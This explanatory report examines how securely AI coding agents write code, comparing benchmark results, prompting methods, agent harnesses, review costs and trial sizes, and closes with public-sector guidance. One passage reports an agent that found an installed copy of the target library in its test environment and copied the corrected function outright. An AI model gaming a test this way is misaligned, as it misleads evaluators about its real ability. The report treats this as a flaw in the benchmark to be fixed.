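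Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models, each in its maker's command-line agent, on the 200 SusVibes tasks and on CyberSecEval, Meta's older test of short pieces of code. The agents solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% securely. Lagonsin reports that in one test the model with the most correct code came last on security. With four models, this would happen by chance one time in four, so it is weak evidence that models whose code is more often correct write less secure code.

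Checkmarx concludes that AI output is "getting unsafer", because the difference between F and J for Claude models grew from 38 to 63 points in one generation. The older figure matches Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, which scored 44.0% for F and 6.0% for J in the first SusVibes tests. However, the difference between the two scores can be written as

F − J = F × (1 − J/F)

so it grows with F even when the secure share of working code, J/F, stays the same. Sonnet 4's secure share was 14%. Had it stayed there, a model with an F of 90% would have a difference of about 78 points. A difference of 63 points, with both scores inside Kabanov's published ranges, means that the newer Claude model's secure share was between 28% and 34%, at least twice as high as before.

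Checkmarx has a point about the number of working but insecure features, which rose from 38 to 63 out of every 100 requested. A team is more likely to release an insecure feature if it works. Checkmarx also acknowledges that the benchmark uses features whose natural implementation is vulnerable, so the rate is probably lower in everyday code.

Kabanov then tried several ways to improve the result:

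| Procedure | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 24% to 36% |
| One-line reminder to follow security best practice | 1 to 8 points higher |
| Maximum reasoning effort | no gain in security, half as many working solutions |
| Threat model before coding | 43% to 49% |
| Threat model before coding and security review afterwards | 47% to 56% |

A threat model lists what an attacker might try and how the code should prevent it. Writing one first accounts for most of the improvement, and the later review adds a few points. Both make security a separate task for the agent, which may be why they work better than a reminder in the original request.

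Checkmarx calls its test of maximum reasoning effort "a targeted spot-check", so the result doesn't establish that reasoning is useless for security. On Veracode's tasks, GPT-5 did far better than its non-reasoning version. More reasoning effort may help only if the model uses it to consider whether the code is secure.

Even a threat model didn't guarantee that the agent would use the right defence. In several failures that Kabanov examined, the agent named that defence in its plan and then wrote vulnerable code. The published accounts don't give the frequency of such cases. Reviewing the code afterwards can catch some of these omissions.

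Estimates of the computing required differ. Lagonsin reports that the extra steps take four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Checkmarx reports about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for the threat model and about 2.5 times as many with the review added. Even with the higher computing use, about half the tasks still didn't end in a secure, working solution.

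### Security advice that breaks the code

Zhao and colleagues had tried a cheaper kind of planning on SusVibes, whose standard prompt already includes a general reminder about security. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 read a list of weakness types, chose the ones it thought relevant, and then wrote the code. In another, the prompt simply named the right type. These results come from the revised benchmark with 186 tasks:

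| Prompt | F | J | J/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent chooses the weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

When the agent chose the relevant types of weakness itself, it produced 13 fewer working solutions but five more that were both working and secure. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it focused on security and neglected required features and unusual cases. The agent also chose poorly, listing 7.2 types per task on average when a task has about 1.1. Even for its secure solutions, it found only two-thirds of the correct types.

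A gain of five tasks is small enough that another run might reverse it. Zhao and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper that such hints reduced the number of secure, working solutions. Kabanov's threat models did much better, but the agents were also about a year newer, so the difference may be due as much to the language models as to the method.

Patir and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval's much shorter tasks:

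| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval | F | J | J/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71% |
| Security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 88% |
| Model criticises and revises its code | 59.7% | 57.1% | 96% |
| Model works in the Codex harness | 96.6% | 91.6% | 95% |

A reminder raised J by 12 points here, with little loss of functionality. A short function usually needs one defence in one place, so a model that includes the defence has little else to get wrong.

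Self-criticism made nearly all the working code secure, but it also broke many programs. One task required the model to encrypt data with AES-CBC. During revision, the model switched to AES-GCM, which offers stronger protection, but the rest of the program was written for AES-CBC and could no longer decrypt the data. Another task required running the system command that lists files, but Qwen2.5-14B replaced the command with code that reads the folder directly. This removed the risk of an attacker inserting their own command, but the output no longer matched what the user had asked for.

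*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports a similar loss when its four models received relevant security information, such as CWE entries, along with the task. Their code became more secure, but so much of it stopped working that J barely improved. Functional tests therefore need to be rerun after a security step, because removing a flaw may also break the feature.

### Whether better coding brings better security

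The Codex harness let GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini work with files and run commands, but gave it no extra security information. With the harness, the model's F on BaxBench rose from 52.6% to 58.2% and its J from 34.2% to 41.8%. Patir and colleagues conclude that getting better at building software can also improve security.

This supports the view that general ability will eventually raise both scores. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since a model that finishes more programs has more chances to finish a secure one. But the harness also raised the secure share of working code, from 65% to 72% on BaxBench. Longer-term results also support the view. In all seven model families that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed, the newest release wrote more code that was both secure and working than the oldest did, and the best SusVibes scores of 2026 rose on both measures.

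The improvement hasn't come with every release, though. Zhao and colleagues compared four models on the tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure 21.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the newer model solved at least twice as many tasks overall. The comparison must have covered few tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer than 20% in any harness, and in SWE-agent the newer model had a higher share of secure solutions.

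It is also unclear how much of the recent progress comes from general ability, because companies may have added security to their training without announcing it. The Veracode scores of October 2025 are some evidence that they did. GPT-5 Mini did as well as the larger GPT-5, which should have had the advantage if general ability were responsible, and the best models from other companies were far behind. A developer could separate the two explanations by training a model on functional rewards alone and comparing how often copies saved earlier and later in training write secure code for tasks that both can solve.

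## How an engineering team can choose a model

A team can use a functional score to rule out models that are too weak for its work, but not to choose among the rest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved the same share of SusVibes tasks in Cursor, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many securely. The team therefore needs to compare the remaining models itself, on tasks like its own and in the harness its developers will use.

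### From a shortlist to a trial

A team should draw its shortlist from a current benchmark that resembles its work. If the team maintains a large application, the benchmark should test changes to whole repositories rather than short functions. The team should drop only the models that are clearly behind, because a gap of a few points is often due to chance.

The best tasks for a trial come from the team's own code history. The SusVibes method also works on private code. Each agent starts from the code as it was before a past security fix and rebuilds the affected feature, and the team checks the result with the tests that came with the fix. A model is unlikely to have seen a private fix in training, which removes the main problem with public tasks.

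An agent may still find the answer in files it can access. Compagna describes a task from Mako, a Python template library, in which Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the library in the project's test environment, printed the corrected function, and copied it character for character. The team should therefore delete later commits and any installed copies of its own packages before a trial.

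Tasks built from past vulnerabilities are hard, so a trial also needs ordinary features, bug fixes and refactoring, in roughly the proportions the team meets them. Cursor's internal test suite, CursorBench, is one example a team can follow. According to Epoch AI, its tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's editor, and its results include cost, tokens and number of steps alongside a correctness score. Cursor also tests most models at several levels of reasoning effort, and a team should do the same if it might pay for the higher levels.

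For each change, the team should record whether it works, whether it passes the security tests, how long the review took and whether the reviewer would merge it. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote each change. The team can also run static analysis and count the findings per change.

### The harness is part of the choice

Plate (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* that GPT-5.5 solved 87.2% of the SusVibes tasks in Cursor and solved 23.5% securely. In Codex, it solved 61.5% and solved 20.1% securely. After Endor Labs revised its scoring in June, the gap between Cursor and Codex stayed above 22 points for tasks solved, but shrank from 3.4 points to 1.6 for tasks solved securely.

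Endor Labs has tested five other models both in Cursor and in their maker's own harness. As before, F is the functional pass rate and J the secure-and-working rate:

| Model | Cursor, F | Cursor, J | Maker's harness, F | Maker's harness, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 72.6% | 29.0% | 59.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 84.9% | 11.2% | 78.2% | 10.6% |
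| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 79.9% | 18.4% | 76.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 75.4% | 20.7% | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 63.1% | 15.6% | 83.2% | 19.6% |

A team choosing between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 by functional score would pick Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, where it leads by 23 points, and Fable 5 in Cursor, where it leads by nearly 10.

Sonnet 5 did badly in Cursor mostly because it ran out of time. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*, found that 65 of 200 tasks hit the time limit on the first attempt in Cursor, compared with 20 in Claude Code. On the tasks that both harnesses completed, Cursor needed about 45% more turns (rounds of model output and tool use). Sonnet 5 also tended to start editing late, so 32 of the 65 interrupted runs left no code. A team that allows more time might see a different ranking.

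Fable 5's results differ for another reason. Compagna found 25 tasks that the model solved securely only in Cursor. In 13 of these, the code it wrote in Claude Code worked but still had the vulnerability. One task involved a file store in LangChain, a library for building AI applications. The store must never access files outside its own folder. In Claude Code, Fable 5's first draft checked every path, including the one used for listing files. Claude Code rejected the edit because the model hadn't read the file it was changing. When the model rewrote the code, it left out the check on the listing path.

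Some of Fable 5's gap comes from the scoring, because Endor Labs discarded 38 of its solutions in Claude Code and 29 in Cursor as known fixes. Cursor also served a mixture of reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the model during the test.

The cause is less clear for GPT-5.5. Plate examined 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex and that at least one other combination solved. GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of these tasks in Codex, which Plate takes as a sign of a limitation in the harness. In nine of the 16, the agent wrote the new feature but didn't connect it properly to the web framework. However, the two models come from the same company, so they may have failed the same tasks because they share weaknesses.

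In the table, security varies more with the model than with the harness. Changing the harness moved J by 4 points on average and by 10 at most, while the six models in Cursor range from 11.2% to 29.0%. This doesn't support the suggestion by both Plate and Compagna that the harness can matter more than the model. Endor Labs has an interest in that claim, since it sells a product that it calls a security harness. Changing the harness moved functional scores by as much as 22 points, about the same as the range between models in Cursor. A team should therefore test the model and harness it will use together, and test them again when either changes.

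### Counting flaws, rework and review

Suppose a team plans N changes that touch on security. If a model's functional pass rate is F and the secure share of its working code is S, then

working but insecure changes = N × F × (1 − S)

Changes that don't work cost the team time instead.

Compagna (2026), in *Sonnet 5 vs Fable 5*, provides figures for an example. To compare the models more fairly, the analysis leaves out tasks on which either model timed out, as well as solutions that reproduced known fixes. In Claude Code, 100 changes would come out like this:

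| Per 100 changes in Claude Code | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 91.3 | 80.8 |
| Working and secure | 22.0 | 25.6 |
| Working but insecure | 69.3 | 55.2 |
| Not working | 8.7 | 19.2 |

For Sonnet 5, S is 22.0/91.3, or 24.1%, and the formula gives 100 × 0.913 × 0.759 = 69.3. Fable 5 leaves 14.1 fewer flawed changes than Sonnet 5 but fails on 10.5 more tasks.

Which model takes less staff time depends on how much work each flawed change causes. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each working change and a developer needs four hours to replace each one that doesn't work, Sonnet 5 requires 80.5 hours (45.7 of review and 34.8 of rework) and Fable 5 requires 117.2 (40.4 and 76.8). These half-hour and four-hour figures are invented, and a team should use its own. With them, Fable 5 requires 36.7 more hours but produces 14.1 fewer flawed changes, so it saves time overall if each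 flawed change adds more than about 2.6 hours of work (36.7/14.1).

In general, if A is the model that solves more tasks but leaves more flaws, the order flips at a cost per flawed change of

(F_A − F_B) × (r − v) / [F_A(1 − S_A) − F_B(1 − S_B)]

where r is the cost of replacing a change that doesn't work and v the cost of reviewing one that does.

The cost of a flawed change depends mainly on whether the reviewers notice it. If they catch a share c of the flaws, each caught flaw takes x hours to fix and each missed one eventually costs m hours, then

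cost per flawed change = c × x + (1 − c) × m

A team that catches 95% of flaws, fixes each in an hour and loses 20 hours to each one it misses loses an average of 0.95 + 1, or 1.95, hours per flaw. It would save about 9 hours per 100 changes by using Sonnet 5 instead of Fable 5. A team that catches only 80% of flaws, needs two hours per fix and loses 40 hours to each missed flaw loses an average of 9.6 hours per flaw, and would save about 99 hours per 100 changes by using Fable 5 instead. The better a team's review, the more reason it has to favour the model that finishes more work.

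In Cursor, Fable 5 scored higher than Sonnet 5 on both measures under the same exclusions, so there is no such trade-off. It scored 93.7% for F, against 93.0% for Sonnet 5, and 42.1% for J, against 23.0%. Fable 5 is therefore the better choice however much harm a flaw would do, unless its price or the excluded timeouts change the result.

Fable 5.1 has since done much better than Fable 5, so the example is useful for its method and not as a recommendation. The example's flaw rates are also far higher than those to expect in everyday work, because every SusVibes task contains a known trap. The formula counts flawed changes rather than vulnerabilities, and one change may contain several.

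### What review costs

Haynes estimated the cost of review from Claude Fable 5.1's September run. The run cost $672 and produced 67 secure solutions, or about $10 each. It also produced 89 working solutions that weren't secure, so a team would have to read all 156 to find the secure ones. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

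- Half an hour is Haynes's guess, and a careful security review of a large change could take much longer.
- The reviewers find every flaw, and repairing the 89 insecure solutions costs nothing.
- The $672 paid for all 200 tasks, but the 67 and the 156 come from the 179 that Endor Labs scores.

With review included, each secure solution from Fable 5.1 costs ($672 + $7,800)/67, or about $126. Claude Opus 5's run cost about $1,116 and produced 132 working solutions, 58 of them secure, so the same calculation gives about $133. Haynes reports that the price of a secure solution fell by 47% from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1. With review included, it fell by only about 5%.

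Haynes also argues that review becomes more expensive as models improve. The total bill does rise when a model finishes more work, and reviewers had more code to read from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5.0. But the review cost of one secure solution fell from about $154 with Fable 5.0 to about $116 with Fable 5.1. This cost is v/S, the price of a review divided by the secure share of working code.

Token prices therefore matter less than they seem to. Fable 5.1's run cost $3.36 per task and Opus 5's about $5.58, and the difference would pay for little more than a minute of the reviewer's time. According to Compagna, much of the difference came from repeated reading. Opus 5 used 75 tool calls per task, compared with 42 for Fable 5.1, and read four times as many cached tokens. Token prices would matter more to a team with thousands of tasks a day, most of which need no human review.

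### How many tasks a comparison needs

A score from a limited number of tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. If the true rate is p and the trial has n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

With 80 tasks and a score of 50%, this is 11 points in either direction. The difference between two models is less certain still, because both scores contain error. For two separate sets of n tasks, the margin of the difference is

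1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Applied to some of the published gaps, it gives:

| Comparison | Measure | Gap, points | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, October: best and worst of 18 models | Security pass rate | 29 | 15 |
| Veracode, July: GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Security pass rate | 6 | 15 |
| Sonar: Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | F | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| SusVibes: GPT-5.5 in Cursor and in Codex | F | 22.3 | 8.8 |
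| SusVibes: GPT-5.5 in Cursor and in Codex | J | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| SusVibes in Cursor: GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | J | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| SusVibes: Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | J | 17.3 | 9.2 |
| SusVibes: Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | J | 3.3 | 9.9 |

The large gaps between models remain after accounting for statistical uncertainty, including the gap between two models with identical functional scores. The order of the top models is uncertain, so a buyer has no statistical reason to prefer Fable 5.1 to Astra on security.

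Planning a trial takes more tasks than the margin suggests, because a real difference can look smaller than it is by bad luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, a team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

tasks for each model. Few teams have that many past vulnerabilities.

The team needs far fewer tasks if it gives both models the same ones. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better, and if the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. For example, the published rates imply that Fable 5 produced 52 secure solutions in Cursor and 34 in Claude Code. Since 25 tasks had secure solutions only in Cursor, about seven must have had them only in Claude Code. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 7 would happen by chance about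 one time in 500. Comparing the results task by task also reduces the margin of error for the 10-point gap from 8.8 points to 6.0.

If two models disagree on a fifth of the tasks, about as often as here, 155 shared tasks are enough to distinguish a score of 50% from one of 60%. With 40 tasks, they would disagree on about eight, and the difference would pass the usual 5% significance threshold only if one model won all eight. A small trial can therefore reveal that a model is a bad choice, but it can't rank two good models. Running each task several times reduces the effect of randomness between runs, which Plate puts at 2 to 3 points, but it doesn't make up for having too few kinds of task.

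Fable 5's 3.6-point lead over Sonnet 5 on J in Claude Code is well within the margin of error. The 14.1-point gap between them in working but insecure changes is probably real, since its margin of error is at most about 12 points. If two models tie in a trial, the team can choose by price, speed or how much its reviewers like the code.

### A safer model or better checks

Veracode argues that choosing a model has "quietly become a security decision". It reasons that a model that fails a third of security tasks leaves less to find, fix and retest than one that fails half. A team could instead take the most capable model and spend its money on checking the output. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, recommends giving agents security rules from the first prompt and then checking their output automatically, so that human judgement isn't the only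 control. Sonar's *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* argues that models can't reliably certify their own output, so independent tools have to verify it.

Veracode's case depends partly on the 18-point gap between the best and worst of its 11 models in July, which it says "isn't noise". If all 11 were equally good and their scores independent, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points, and one of 18 would occur roughly one time in 20. This estimate allows for every model facing the same mix of easy and hard weaknesses. Without that adjustment, the expected gap would be about 18 points. Better evidence is that OpenAI's models have led in several editions with different sets of competitors.

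The two approaches also multiply. If checks catch a share c of the flaws, the number that get through is

N × F × (1 − S) × (1 − c)

If one model leaves 50 flaws in 100 working changes and another leaves 32, choosing the second spares a team without checks 18 flaws. If the team's checks catch 80% of flaws, 10 get through from the first model and 6.4 from the second, a difference of 3.6. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would stop 5 more of the first model's flaws. A safer model therefore helps teams with weak checks most, though better checks would help them even more.

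The calculation assumes that checks catch both models' flaws equally well. But scanners have no rule for many of the mistakes in SusVibes, such as a listing function that skips a check, and reviewers get tired. Even a caught flaw takes time to fix, as the example with Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 showed.

If two models do the work equally well, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 did in Cursor, the team should choose the safer one, since it gives up no features by doing so. If the more capable model leaves more flaws, the team can use the formulas above to decide. Code from every model tested so far still needs checking. A threat model before coding and a security review afterwards also raised J by more than most differences between leading models. Veracode and Sonar sell checking tools, so they would profit from advice to check code or to add these two steps.

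### Guidance from public bodies

The UK Government's *AI Insights*, last updated in December 2025, advises government developers to try different models and use the simplest one that meets their needs, mainly to save time and energy. It also advises them to have a person review every merge into the main branch, keep changes small enough for reviewers to follow, and use other vendors' scanning tools in addition to the assistant's own. Developers remain responsible for the code and should commit only changes they understand. The guidance's examples, which include StarCoder2 and GPT-4, are more dated than its advice on process.

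Defra, the UK's environment department, requires AI-written code to pass SonarQube before anyone merges it. This requirement is easy to enforce, but a pass means only that the code broke none of SonarQube's rules.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more worried about code that nobody reviews. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in March 2026 that AI-generated code posed intolerable risks for many organisations. Chismon still expects businesses to adopt it and wants security staff to prepare. The recommendations include AI-powered review of all code, whether people or models wrote it, and fixed limits on what a program can do, which hold even after an attacker has compromised it. Of the safeguards in this section, only those limits still work when the model, the scanner and the reviewer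 have all missed the same flaw.

The newest official document is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (October 2026). It is for people who do vibe coding and those who oversee it, including staff responsible for compliance and data security.

In the United States, the main reference is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of general software development practices from the standards agency NIST. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page lists a draft of version 1.2, published for comment in December 2025, and a supplement on generative AI from July 2024. The supplement is mainly for organisations that develop AI models, so it is little help to a team that only uses one to write code. Sonar wants NIST to address this by requiring independent automated checks. Meanwhile, a team can apply the framework's ordinary practices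 to generated code, which needs at least as much review and testing as code from a new colleague.
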